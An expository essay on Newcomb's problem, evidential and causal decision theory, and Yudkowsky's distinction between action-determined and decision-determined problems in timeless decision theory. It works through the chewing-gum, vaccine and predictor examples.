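# Action-determined and decision-determined problems in timeless decision theory, and how far its scope exceeds causal decision theory

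## Newcomb's problem and the rival ways of valuing an option

In an action-determined problem, the only thing about the agent that affects its payoff is what it does. In a decision-determined problem, the payoff may also depend on what the agent is disposed to choose, which others can sometimes work out before it acts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew this distinction in his manuscript *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). He claimed that causal decision theory (CDT), an established account of rational choice, gives the best answer to action-determined problems, and that his own timeless decision theory (TDT) does so for the wider class of decision-determined problems. The example behind the distinction is Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice.

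The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it to decision theorists in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is open and holds $1,000. Box B is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Some time earlier a predictor with an excellent record, whom Yudkowsky calls Omega, forecast what the agent would do. If Omega expected the agent to take only box B, Omega put the million in it; if Omega expected the agent to take both, Omega left it empty. The agent knows all of this, and nothing the agent does now can alter what is in the box. Four totals are possible:

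| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whichever column the agent is in, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. An option dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world, so the dominance principle recommends taking both. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his textbook on rational choice, strengthens the argument by imagining a friend who has seen inside the closed box and has agreed to signal which option is better. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent knows her advice without looking at the signal and could follow it even if she did not exist.

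But nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who takes two leaves with a thousand. An agent who wants only money therefore seems to have every reason to take one box. Schwarz sees no consensus in sight after more than fifty years, and new treatments still appear, including *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026).

### Evidence and causation

An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Those probabilities must depend on the option. Schwarz gives the example of a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying spoils her fun in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. Her argument, which has the same form as the dominance argument for taking two boxes, is bad because studying makes her more likely to pass. Suppose she has a 90%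 chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not, and that she values passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of −0.6.

So dominance is a safe guide only when the states of the world are independent of the options, and that independence can be evidential or causal. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, it is more likely to land heads on the next toss, even though the first toss has no effect on the second. The student's studying is both evidence that she will pass and a cause of her passing, so she doesn't need to ask which relation should count. The agent in Newcomb's problem does need to ask, because taking one box is strong evidence that box B is full but does nothing to fill it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of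 Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the essential feature of the case is that the inferior act is correlated with a good state that it does not cause.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an option by the outcomes to expect on learning that the agent has chosen it. CDT values an option by the outcomes that the act would cause. Causal diagrams, which Yudkowsky takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, make the difference exact. A causal diagram has a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Each node's value depends on the nodes that point to it and on some independent chance. In a garden, for example, the season might determine whether a timer runs the sprinkler, and the sprinkler wets the path. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry. Someone who switches it on by hand learns nothing about the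 season, though the path still gets wet. Switching it on is an intervention, which is represented on the diagram by deleting the arrows that lead into the sprinkler's node, setting the node's value directly, and letting the change run forward along the remaining arrows.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's earlier state of mind causes both the agent's act and Omega's prediction, and the prediction determines the contents of box B. Observing the act therefore gives evidence about the earlier state, and so about whether the box is full. Setting the act from outside cuts its link to the earlier state, so the probability that the box is full does not change.

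The two formulas differ by a single mark. Write u(o) for the utility of an outcome o, and p for the agent's probabilities:

EDT: expected utility of act a = Σ u(o) · p(o | a)

CDT: expected utility of act a = Σ u(o) · p(o | â)

The sum is over all possible outcomes. The expression p(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of outcome o given that the agent does a. The hat in p(o | â) indicates that an intervention has set the act.

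Suppose that Omega is right 90% of the time, whichever option the agent takes, and that utility is simply money. For EDT:

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

CDT needs a probability that box B is full, and because no act affects the contents, the same probability p goes into both lines:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

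Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is, which is the dominance argument again. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, while an EDT agent takes one. With these payoffs, EDT favours one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, so the theories disagree even if Omega is often wrong. A causal theorist would still take both boxes if the prediction were certain to be correct. Howard Sobel argued that even then, an agent who takes one box and finds the million would have done better by taking both.

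CDT predates this formulation. Robert Stalnaker proposed the basic idea in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. They replaced the probability of a state given the act with the probability that the state would hold if the agent were to perform the act. They also named the two rival quantities, using "value" for how good the news of an act would be and "utility" for how effective the act is at getting what the agent wants. Brian Skyrms and Lewis later formulated CDT without conditionals. They divided the possibilities according to the facts that the agent cannot influence, valued the act under each, and averaged. In Newcomb's problem those facts include the contents of the box, so the agent should again take both boxes under this version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the formulations agree wherever their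 background assumptions hold.

EDT has attractions besides the million dollars. It does not need the notion of cause, which many philosophers have found obscure, and it can be applied with weaker evidence. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that an EDT agent can estimate everything it needs by watching similar agents face the same problem and recording what they chose and what they got. A CDT agent needs to know what would happen under interventions, which observation alone may not reveal.

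But an EDT agent will sometimes pay to avoid information. In one of Schwarz's exercises, the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the closed box unless the agent first hands over £100,000, and an EDT agent pays. If the agent saw the contents, its choice would no longer be evidence about them, so it would take both boxes, and people who take both boxes usually find the closed box empty. At the 95% accuracy Schwarz assumes, that prospect is worth £51,000, while paying and then taking one box is worth £850,000. It is odd for a theory of rational choice to recommend paying so much not to learn a relevant fact, especially when the agent already knows what it would do on learning it.

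The conflict in Newcomb's problem also arises in less fanciful settings. Lewis observed in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike is a Newcomb problem for each of them. In Schwarz's version, a prisoner gets five years if both confess, one year if both stay silent, no time for confessing while the partner stays silent, and eight years for staying silent while the partner confesses. Confessing brings a shorter sentence whatever the partner does. But if each is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice, the expected sentence under EDT is four years for confessing and 2.4 years for staying silent.

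### The chewing-gum problem

If Newcomb's problem were the only test, someone impressed by the million dollars could adopt EDT and stop there. Yudkowsky sets beside it a medical case, his version of what he calls Solomon's problem, in which EDT is the theory that seems to go wrong. A study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of fifty, against 10% of people who do not. That looks like an excellent reason to give up gum. Then a second study finds a gene, CGTA, that most gum-chewers carry, and breaks the deaths down by gene:

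| | CGTA present | CGTA absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Do not chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

Among carriers, chewing lowers the death rate by ten percentage points. Among everybody else it lowers it by three. Gum protects the throat, and chewers die more often only because the gene that makes people prone to abscesses also inclines them to chew. (The two studies do not quite fit together. No mixture of 89% and 8% averages out at 90%, and no mixture of 99% and 11% comes down to 10%. The argument does not depend on this.)

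Suppose an agent must decide whether to chew without knowing whether it has the gene, and that 95% of chewers carry CGTA but only 5% of non-chewers do. EDT conditions on the act. If the agent chews, the chance of death is 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8%, or about 85%. If it does not, the chance is 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11%, or about 15%. An EDT agent therefore does not chew. Under CDT, the probability of having the gene is the same for both options, because chewing does not change anyone's genes. If that probability is one half, the risk of death is 48.5% with chewing and 55% without. Whatever the probability, chewing lowers the risk by between three and ten percentage points, so a CDT agent chews.

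Here CDT's answer looks right to most people. An agent who abstains to avoid the bad news still has the same genes and gives up the protection. Similar cases were familiar long before Yudkowsky's. Skyrms discussed one in 1980, citing R. A. Fisher's suggestion that a common genetic cause might explain the correlation between smoking and lung cancer. Skyrms argued that if Fisher had been right, a person who enjoyed smoking would have been foolish to quit in order to make the gene less likely.

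Ellery Eells defended EDT in the early 1980s by arguing that an agent who reflects on its own evidence will not treat the act as bad news. Suppose the gene works by producing a craving for gum, and the agent has already noticed whether it has the craving. The agent then already has all the evidence about the gene that its choice could provide, so EDT also favors chewing. This is a good reply if the agent has that much insight into its own motives, but that is a lot to assume. The reply is also unwelcome to anyone drawn to EDT by the million dollars. Eells applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem, where the agent's beliefs and desires are the common cause of the choice and the prediction, and concluded that an EDT agent should take both boxes.

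Many people want to take one box and also chew the gum, but neither formula, applied in the straightforward way, recommends both. Yudkowsky designed TDT to do so. Under TDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the abstract computation that produces its decision, wherever that computation is run. Omega's forecast depends on that output, so the agent treats its choice as determining the forecast too. It treats the gene as fixed because the gene does not depend on the output.

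### Where the distinction comes from

Yudkowsky first described the theory in 2009, in posts on LessWrong, the discussion site he had started that February. In July, in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, he wrote that he had a theory "tentatively labeled" timeless decision theory, which would take a long series of posts to explain. He approached the subject through his work on self-modifying AI, and he expected that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would stop being a CDT agent if it foresaw problems like Newcomb's. He also wrote that the theory worked only where the behaviour of others was a function of the agent's own choice in the case at hand. A month later, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he described the class of problems that suited the theory as those where the payoff depends on the agent's algorithm only through the type of decision it produces. The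 2010 manuscript developed this description into the definition of decision-determined problems and compared them with action-determined problems.

LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory* entry now describes functional decision theory as TDT's replacement. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares posted a paper on the newer theory on 13 October 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Academic philosophers have been slow to take it up. Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he recommended accepting a resubmission with major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it had already gone through one round of revision and still had serious problems. Schwarz also thinks the theory is wrong, which he calls a separate point.

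## What makes a problem action-determined or decision-determined

Whether a problem is action-determined or decision-determined depends on how it turns facts about the agent into a payoff. Yudkowsky calls the rule that does this the problem's mechanism. It works in steps, from facts about the agent and the world to an outcome. Newcomb's problem has two steps. Suppose that at 7AM, Omega predicts the agent's choice and, depending on its prediction, either puts a million dollars in box B or leaves it empty. At 8AM, the agent takes one box or both and keeps the contents. The agent's age, reasons and favorite theory of rational choice affect the payoff only by affecting whether it takes one box or two.

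### Decisions, actions and timing

At 7AM the agent has not yet acted, so Omega forecasts the agent's decision-type, which is the choice the agent in fact makes at a given decision point, treated as a fact about the agent that others can predict. An agent that will take only box B at 8AM already has the decision-type "one box" at 7AM, so Omega can know it without anything travelling back in time. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, and neither affects the other, but both will give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, so anyone who has seen one display can say what the other will show.

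A decision-type is far from a full description of an agent. Two agents who make the same choice have the same decision-type, even if one calculated the expected utilities and the other just likes closed boxes.

The names of the two classes suggest a contrast between intending and doing, but Yudkowsky explains in a footnote that "decision" and "action" refer to the same branch point. An agent that resolves at breakfast to take one box, and then takes both at 8AM, has the decision-type "two boxes". A predictor that relied on the breakfast resolution would simply be wrong about it. The difference between the classes is in when the mechanism may use the choice:

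- A problem is action-determined if its mechanism refers to no property of the agent except acts the agent has already performed.
- A problem is decision-determined if its mechanism refers to no property of the agent except its decision-types, which the mechanism may use before the agent acts.

Newcomb's problem is decision-determined because both of its steps depend on the agent's choice and on nothing else about the agent. It is not action-determined, because the 7AM step depends on a choice the agent has not yet made.

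Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined. If a payoff depends on which button an agent pressed, it depends on the choice the agent made at that point, which is the agent's decision-type. A decision-determined problem may use that choice before the agent acts, but it does not have to. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, so the class of decision-determined problems is strictly larger.

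Yudkowsky adds the restriction that the mechanism may use only decisions that the agent definitely faces. Without it, a problem could reward or punish an agent for what it would do in situations that never arise. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the recipient never faces Newcomb's problem, the payment depends on a purely hypothetical choice, so the case is not decision-determined. But if the recipient is certain to face it the next day, the two days together form a decision-determined problem. Assuming perfect predictors, taking both boxes then brings a total of $1,001,000, and taking one brings $1,000,000. Some well-known puzzles violate the restriction, including ones where a prediction determines whether the agent will face the choice at all.

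### One map for every agent

Since nothing about the agent matters except its decision-type, a decision-determined problem amounts to a map from decision-types to probability distributions over outcomes. Call the map f. For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor:

f(one box) = $1,000,000 for certain

f(two boxes) = $1,000 for certain

The mechanism may also involve chance. A predictor that is right 90% of the time behaves like one that finds out the decision-type and then reports the wrong choice one time in ten:

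f(one box) = $1,000,000 with probability 0.9, $0 with probability 0.1

f(two boxes) = $1,000 with probability 0.9, $1,001,000 with probability 0.1

The same map from choices to payoffs still applies to every agent, provided that Omega errs equally often for all agents who make the same choice. If Omega misread nervous agents more often than calm ones, the payoff would depend on nervousness as well as on the choice, and the problem would no longer be decision-determined.

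The map hides the fact that the mechanism uses the decision-type twice. To bring it out, let g(x, y) be the payoff when Omega forecasts choice x at 7AM and the agent makes choice y at 8AM. The function g has four values, which are the four totals in the usual table for Newcomb's problem. With a perfect predictor, x and y are always the same, so only two of the four can occur:

f(d) = g(d, d)

With the 90% predictor, all four can occur, but not equally often. Writing d′ for the choice the agent does not make, the chance of each outcome comes from the mixture

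f(d) = 0.9 · g(d, d) + 0.1 · g(d′, d)

where the sum means that the agent receives g(d, d) with probability 0.9 and g(d′, d) with probability 0.1. CDT compares options by changing y while leaving x alone, which is why it recommends both boxes. If a problem is action-determined, there is no x for the payoff to depend on, so it makes no difference whether one changes the act alone or the decision-type as a whole.

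Yudkowsky calls a problem algorithm-invariant if all agents who make the same decision get the same payoffs, however they reached that decision. Their payoffs need only have the same probabilities, since two agents who make the same choice against an imperfect predictor may receive different amounts. Every decision-determined problem with a single map f is algorithm-invariant, because f takes the choice as its only input. For example, an agent that takes one box by following TDT has the same chance of each payoff as one that does so by following EDT.

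A rule that refers only to choices does not guarantee that the map is the same for everyone, at least when one of those choices belongs to a duplicate of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent named Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, and a game that punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of Fiona. Suppose the options are left and right, and the copy chooses left. Carl, who follows CDT, can win by choosing right. Fiona loses if she chooses left, but if she were an agent who chose right, her copy would choose right too, and she would still lose. Only Carl can win, even though the rules are the same for both players. Yudkowsky and Soares think Fiona's result should be compared with Carl's result in a game with a copy of Carl. They do not know how to make that kind of translation in general, or whether every such problem has a counterpart for every other theory.

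### Why observed payoffs do not settle the class

Problems with different mechanisms can also have the same map from choices to winnings. A choice between a button that pays $1,000,000 and one that pays $1,000 is action-determined, but its map has the same entries as the map for Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor.

The same list might even come from a problem that is not decision-determined at all. The following case adapts an example of Yudkowsky's about two vaccines. The residents of a town choose between a red vaccine and a blue one. Everyone who chooses red stays well, and everyone who chooses blue falls ill. At least three mechanisms would produce this record:

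- The red vaccine works and the blue one does not. What happens to each resident depends on the injection, so the problem is action-determined.
- Neither vaccine does anything. The night before, a poisoner who is an excellent judge of character infects everyone who is going to choose blue. The problem is decision-determined but not action-determined.
- Neither vaccine does anything, but a gene protects some residents from the disease and also gives them a strong liking for red. The outcome depends on the gene, which is neither an act nor a decision-type.

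In all three cases, residents who choose the same color have the same fate, however they came to choose it. The record looks algorithm-invariant even where the mechanism depends on a gene. Identifying the mechanism would require interfering with it. A doctor could assign the vaccines at random that morning. If the red vaccine works, the residents' health will follow the color they receive. Otherwise it will follow the color they would have chosen. To distinguish the poisoner from the gene, the doctor could persuade some of the blue-choosers to switch to red a day earlier, before the poisoner makes his rounds. They will stay well if there is a poisoner, because he will no longer target them, but they will still fall ill if a gene is responsible.

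Omega's record of success in Newcomb's problem is ambiguous in the same way. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* discusses an example from the philosopher William MacAskill, in which Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take two, and the predictor bases its forecast on nationality. The forecasts may be accurate, and most people who take one box may find the million, but a Scot who takes both boxes will usually get $1,001,000. The essay concludes that functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes here, as CDT does, because the forecast does not depend on the agent's decision procedure. A description of Newcomb's problem therefore has to include how the predictor makes its forecast, because its accuracy alone does not settle whether the problem is action-determined or decision-determined.

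### Sorting the standard cases

The table applies the definitions to six problems, taking them at their word.

| Problem | What the payoff depends on | Action-determined? | Decision-determined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons with different prizes | The button the agent has pressed | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem, perfect predictor | The choice, used at 7AM and again at 8AM | No | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem, 90% predictor | The choice, used twice, and a chance of error that is the same for all who choose alike | No | Yes |
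| Nozick's original version | The choice, and whether the agent flips a coin to make it | No | Only if flipping a coin counts as a choice of its own |
| A predictor who hates one theory's followers | The choice, and the theory behind it | No | No |
| The chewing-gum problem | The act, and whether the agent has the gene | No | No |

Yudkowsky notes in a footnote that in Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem, unlike the modern one, the predictor leaves box B empty for anyone it expects to decide by flipping a coin. Suppose one agent takes only box B after thinking it over, and another takes only box B because a coin landed heads. The first finds a million dollars and the second finds nothing. If the only decision-types are "one box" and "two boxes", these agents made the same decision but received different payoffs, so the problem is not algorithm-invariant.

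Adding "flip a coin" to the list of choices can bring the problem back into the class. With a perfect predictor, the new entry in the map is an even chance of $0 and $1,000, and it is the same for everybody who flips. This addition seems reasonable, since an agent can flip a coin whatever decision theory it follows. But such additions need a limit. If "take one box because EDT recommends it" could be a choice in its own right, a predictor could reward or punish people for their theories and the problem would still count as decision-determined, so the class would exclude almost nothing.

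Another way to deal with coins is to let the payoff vary smoothly with the odds. Suppose the decision-type is the probability q that the agent takes one box, and Omega, which knows q but not how the coin will land, fills box B with the same probability. The agent always takes box B, and it takes the extra $1,000 with probability 1 − q. Its expected payoff is

q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000

which comes to $500,500 for a fair coin. This version is decision-determined without any special entry for randomizers, because it treats all agents with the same q alike.

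Yudkowsky uses a plainer case to show what the definition excludes: a predictor who hates the followers of one theory, Q. If a follower of Q and a follower of a rival theory both take one box, the predictor can leave the Q-follower's box empty and fill the other's. No choice will get the Q-follower the million, because the predictor is responding to the theory rather than the choice.

Rewarding a theory can look similar to rewarding a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rule that always picks the alphabetically first option, and a predictor that rewards exactly those agents who follow the rule. If the options were "both" and "one", that predictor would pay people who choose "both" because of its spelling, but not people who choose it for the money. The problem would be decision-determined if the predictor paid everyone it expected to choose "both". There is a further dispute about whether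 rewards of that kind fairly test an agent's rationality, but the definitions do not depend on the answer.

### The trouble with the gene

The chewing-gum problem, in the last row of the table, fits neither class on a strict reading of Yudkowsky's definitions. The gene CGTA has a large effect on the outcome, but it is a property of the agent, not an act or a decision-type. Yet CDT gives the answer that most people accept for this problem. If CDT handles it well, the action-determined class, as defined, leaves out some of the problems that CDT is good at.

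The difficulty affects every problem of this family. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, uses a parasite, *Toxoplasma gondii*, in place of the gene. In his example, infection makes people more likely to adore cats and also more likely to suffer unpleasant symptoms, while adoring cats has no effect on anyone's health. Let s be the small pleasure of adoring cats and B the large cost of the symptoms, and let P(N | C) and P(N | not C) be the chances of symptoms for people who do and do not adore cats. EDT recommends adoring cats only if

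s / B > P(N | C) − P(N | not C)

If the symptoms are a thousand times as bad as the cats are good, an EDT agent gives up cats when the two chances of symptoms differ by more than a tenth of a percentage point. CDT uses the same chance of symptoms for both options, so it rates adoring cats higher by s whatever the numbers are. Altair regards CDT's answer as clearly correct. But here too the outcome depends on an infection, which is neither an act nor a decision-type.

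Work on learning agents supports the strict reading. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, begin with the dualistic model, in which the environment has no information about the agent except its actions. They consider this accurate for a chess program. In this model, each action a has its own probability distribution over outcomes, P_a, and the agent picks the action with the best distribution. An action-determined problem has this form. Everitt and colleagues say that neither Newcomb's problem nor the parasite problem properly fits this form, because it is unclear what P_a should be.

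The chewing-gum figures show why. CDT's pair of risks (48.5% with gum and 55% without) and EDT's pair (about 85% and 15%) could each go into a map from choices to outcomes, but they lead to opposite choices. In Newcomb's problem, it was safe to build f from the success rates of people who take one box and people who take two, because the choice fixed the forecast. It isn't safe with the gum, because those success rates mostly reflect which people chose to chew.

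### Allowing for a background fact

An obvious repair is to let the outcome depend on a fixed background fact as well as the act. This proposal and the test of it that follows are independent analysis, not Yudkowsky's.

The idea has some appeal because it explains why CDT does well with the gum. Carriers face one simple problem and non-carriers face another, and each is action-determined when taken alone. The agent does not know which one it is in, but its choice has no bearing on that, and chewing is better in both. If b is the background fact, the chance of an outcome o when the agent performs act a is

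Σ P(b) · P(o | b, a)

where the sum is over the possible background facts. This is a mixture of action-determined problems, with weights that are the same for every option.

But Newcomb's problem can be split up in the same way. When the agent arrives at 8AM, the contents of box B are already fixed. The agent faces one action-determined problem if the box is full and another if it is empty, and by the dominance argument taking two boxes is better in both. So the repair makes Newcomb's problem action-determined too, which removes the distinction the definitions were supposed to draw. In their formal model, Everitt and colleagues use the same causal diagram for Newcomb's problem and the parasite problem, with a hidden state that influences both the agent's action and what the agent gets. The structure of the diagram is the same whether that hidden state is a gene or a prediction.

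The two problems differ in whether the agent's disposition helps to determine the background fact. In the chewing-gum problem, the gene comes first and helps to produce the disposition to chew, so a more detailed diagram would have an arrow from the gene to the disposition. In Newcomb's problem, Omega uses the agent's existing disposition to decide what to put in the box, so the arrow would run from the disposition to the contents of the box. The repair therefore needs a second condition, that the agent's decision-type must not help to determine the background fact.

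Yudkowsky and Soares retell an argument from Yudkowsky's manuscript that gives a way to check this condition. They offer a CDT agent two binding commitments. One is to take a single box, and it takes effect before Omega makes its prediction. The other is to give up smoking, in a version of the medical case where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and it takes effect before the cancer spreads. The agent is eager to accept the commitment about the box, since it will probably bring a million dollars, but has no interest in the one about smoking. An early change in what the agent will choose changes the contents of the box but not the lesion. Someone who committed early to giving up gum would likewise have the same genes, and would lose the protection.

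With the second condition in place, the chewing-gum problem is action-determined and Newcomb's problem is not. This is close to Yudkowsky's looser description later in the manuscript, which limits CDT's scope to problems where the agent's dispositions have no influence apart from its actions. The gene influences the disposition to chew, but that disposition affects only whether the agent chews. MacAskill's predictor problem is also action-determined, because a person's nationality is a background fact that the decision-type does not settle. This fits the verdict that both theories should take two boxes there.

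But the repair also admits the predictor who hates the followers of Q. The theory an agent follows, like the gene, is in place before the agent chooses and is not determined by the choice. CDT's advice is sensible enough here, since an agent whose box is empty because of the theory it already follows may as well take the extra $1,000. The result is still unwelcome, because the definitions were meant to exclude problems that pay agents according to how they reason. To exclude the hostile predictor, the repair needs a third condition, that the background fact must not be a fact about the agent's decision procedure. A gene may influence how someone reasons and still meet this condition, as long as its effect on the throat would be the same if the reasoning were different. Two carriers who both chew have the same 89% risk whatever arguments persuaded them, whereas two agents who both take one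 box from the hostile predictor have different chances of a million dollars solely because they reason differently.

There is a cost to changing only one of the two definitions. The chewing-gum problem would be action-determined in the repaired sense, but its mechanism would still mention a gene, so it would fail the original test for being decision-determined. The smaller class would no longer lie inside the larger one. The definition of decision-determined problems therefore needs the same allowance for background facts, under the same conditions. The map f then takes two inputs, the decision-type d and the background fact b, and the distribution attached to each choice becomes

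Σ P(b) · f(d, b)

For the gum, this gives 48.5% and 55% when half the population carries the gene. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box depend on d, so there is no background fact left to average over and the map is the same as before.

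## What causal decision theory does inside and outside its class

In an action-determined problem, nothing responds to an agent's choice until the agent has acted on it. Yudkowsky argues that on such problems no agent can do better, on average, than one who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and knows how the problem works. An agent can still use CDT to choose an action in other problems, but doing so can leave the agent much worse off.

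### Why no agent does better on action-determined problems

Since everyone who performs an act a in such a problem faces the same probability distribution over outcomes, P_a, an agent who performs a can expect

Σ u(o) · P_a(o)

where the sum is over all possible outcomes. CDT's formula has p(o | â) in place of P_a(o), meaning the probability of outcome o if an intervention sets the act. In this class the two are equal. The mechanism takes nothing from the agent except the act, so the outcome does not depend on whether the act came from the agent's own deliberation or from outside. The value that CDT gives an act is then the average payoff of the agents who perform it, and a CDT agent picks the act with the highest value. Another agent can match this by choosing the same act, but there is nothing better to choose. Tossing a coin doesn't help either, because it only averages the values of several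 acts, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them.

The argument extends to background facts that the agent's decision-type does not influence, such as the gene in the chewing-gum problem, provided that we compare only agents for whom those facts are the same. A carrier who follows CDT's advice and chews does much worse than a non-carrier who ignores it. Yudkowsky does not count this against the carrier's rationality, because she may wish for different genes but has no reason to wish for a different way of deciding.

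In action-determined problems, a CDT agent never accepts a loss to bind itself in advance, because a commitment would change only its act, and it would choose the best act anyway. It also never accepts a loss to avoid information, because nobody treats it differently for being informed and it can ignore what it learns. An agent that always picks the alphabetically first option gets the same payoff as a CDT agent whenever that option is the best one, so the class is not rigged in CDT's favor.

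### Determinative symmetry

Yudkowsky attributes CDT's success on these problems to what he calls determinative symmetry. This symmetry holds when everything an agent believes its choice determines also enters the deliberation that produces the choice.

His example is a CDT agent called Randy, who must press one of two buttons at 7AM on a Monday. The brown button trips a lever that delivers $1,000, and the orange button pops a balloon that releases $10,000. The money arrives five seconds after Randy chooses, too late to influence his choice, but his beliefs about the money can influence it. If those beliefs are accurate, the consequences of each button help determine, through them, which one he presses. He presses the orange button and gets $10,000.

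Suppose that pressing the orange button also cancels a deposit of $1,000,000 that would otherwise reach Randy's account on Wednesday. The brown button is then worth $1,001,000 and the orange button $10,000. If Randy knows about the deposit and takes it into account, he presses the brown button. If he doesn't know about it, he presses the orange button and ends up $991,000 worse off. Yudkowsky adds a stranger possibility, in which Randy knows about the deposit but for some reason ignores it when deciding. He then considers only two of the three sums that depend on his choice, and does worse than an agent who considers all three.

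Yudkowsky thinks a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem makes the same omission. The agent knows that Omega filled box B or left it empty according to the agent's decision-type. But it holds the box's contents fixed when it compares its options, so this knowledge doesn't affect the comparison. It treats the prediction as it would treat a gene, as a fact about its circumstances that is merely correlated with its choice.

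A causal theorist can object to the comparison with Randy. Randy's action is wrong by CDT's own standard, because pressing the orange button causes the loss of the deposit. But the theorist denies that taking both boxes causes box B to be empty, and so denies that the agent has overlooked anything. Whether symmetry holds depends on what one takes the choice to determine. If the choice is an act performed at 8AM, it determines only which boxes the agent carries away, and a CDT agent takes full account of that. If the choice is also the decision-type that Omega forecast at 7AM, it determines the contents of box B as well, and a CDT agent ignores this. Determinative symmetry therefore explains why CDT agents earn less in Newcomb's problem, but it does not by itself establish that an agent deliberating at 8AM ought to count what its decision-type did at 7AM.

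### Two meanings of scope

CDT gives an answer to Newcomb's problem even though the problem is not action-determined. Its formula needs only a list of options, a utility for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome if the agent were to perform each act, and Newcomb's problem supplies all of these. The formula has no term for how the million dollars came to be in the box, so the calculation runs as usual, and the answer is to take both boxes. Plane geometry will likewise give a distance between London and Sydney, even though the Earth is round. Yudkowsky considers it unfortunate that CDT does not return an error message for Newcomb's problem.

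The scope of a decision theory can therefore mean the set of problems for which it gives an answer, or the set of problems on which following its answer earns the most. CDT already gives answers far beyond the action-determined class, so TDT has little to add there. Yudkowsky claims that TDT's advantage is that its answers earn more. Many causal theorists would agree that they do. Schwarz, for example, accepts that one-boxers usually end up richer but still holds that taking both boxes is the rational choice.

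CDT seems less able to give an answer at all in a puzzle that Yudkowsky takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The agent does not know whether the predictor has already moved or will wait to see which boxes the agent takes, then fill box B only if the agent has left box A behind. A second predictor, who has never been wrong, announces that either the agent will take both boxes and the first predictor will move afterwards, or the agent will take only box B and the first predictor has already moved. A CDT agent should take only box B if the first predictor is still waiting, and both boxes if it has already moved.

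CDT can still produce an answer, but the answer depends on what the agent expects itself to do. Let q be the agent's probability that it will take both boxes. Given the announcement, q is also the probability that the first predictor is still waiting. If the first predictor never errs, the causal values are:

One box: $1,000,000

Two boxes: q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000

Taking both boxes is better only if q is below 0.001. So an agent almost sure it will take one box has reason to take both, and an agent sure it will take both has reason to take one. CDT recommends a choice for every value of q, but acting on the recommendation, or even expecting to, can change it.

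### What the answer costs in Newcomb's problem

The cost of CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem depends on how strongly the agent's decision-type influences the contents of box B. Suppose the box is full with probability p₁ for agents who will take one box and p₂ for agents who will take both, and let ε = p₁ − p₂. The average payoffs are:

One box: p₁ × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p₂ × $1,000,000 + $1,000

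One-boxers are therefore ahead by

$1,000,000 × ε − $1,000

which is positive when ε is greater than 0.001. For a predictor that is equally accurate about both kinds of agent, p₁ is the accuracy and p₂ is one minus the accuracy, so the threshold comes at 50.05%.

| Predictor's accuracy | ε | Average for one box | Average for two boxes | Advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
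| 90% | 0.8 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 51% | 0.02 | $510,000 | $491,000 | $19,000 |
| 50.05% | 0.001 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
| 50.005% | 0.0001 | $500,050 | $500,950 | −$900 |

A predictor's overall record is a poor guide to ε. Yudkowsky points out in a footnote that if everyone tested so far had taken only box B, a predictor could build a perfect record by putting a million dollars in the box every time. ε would then be zero, and the next agent would do better to take both boxes. The decision-type must also influence what is in the box, which it does not if the predictor relies on nationality.

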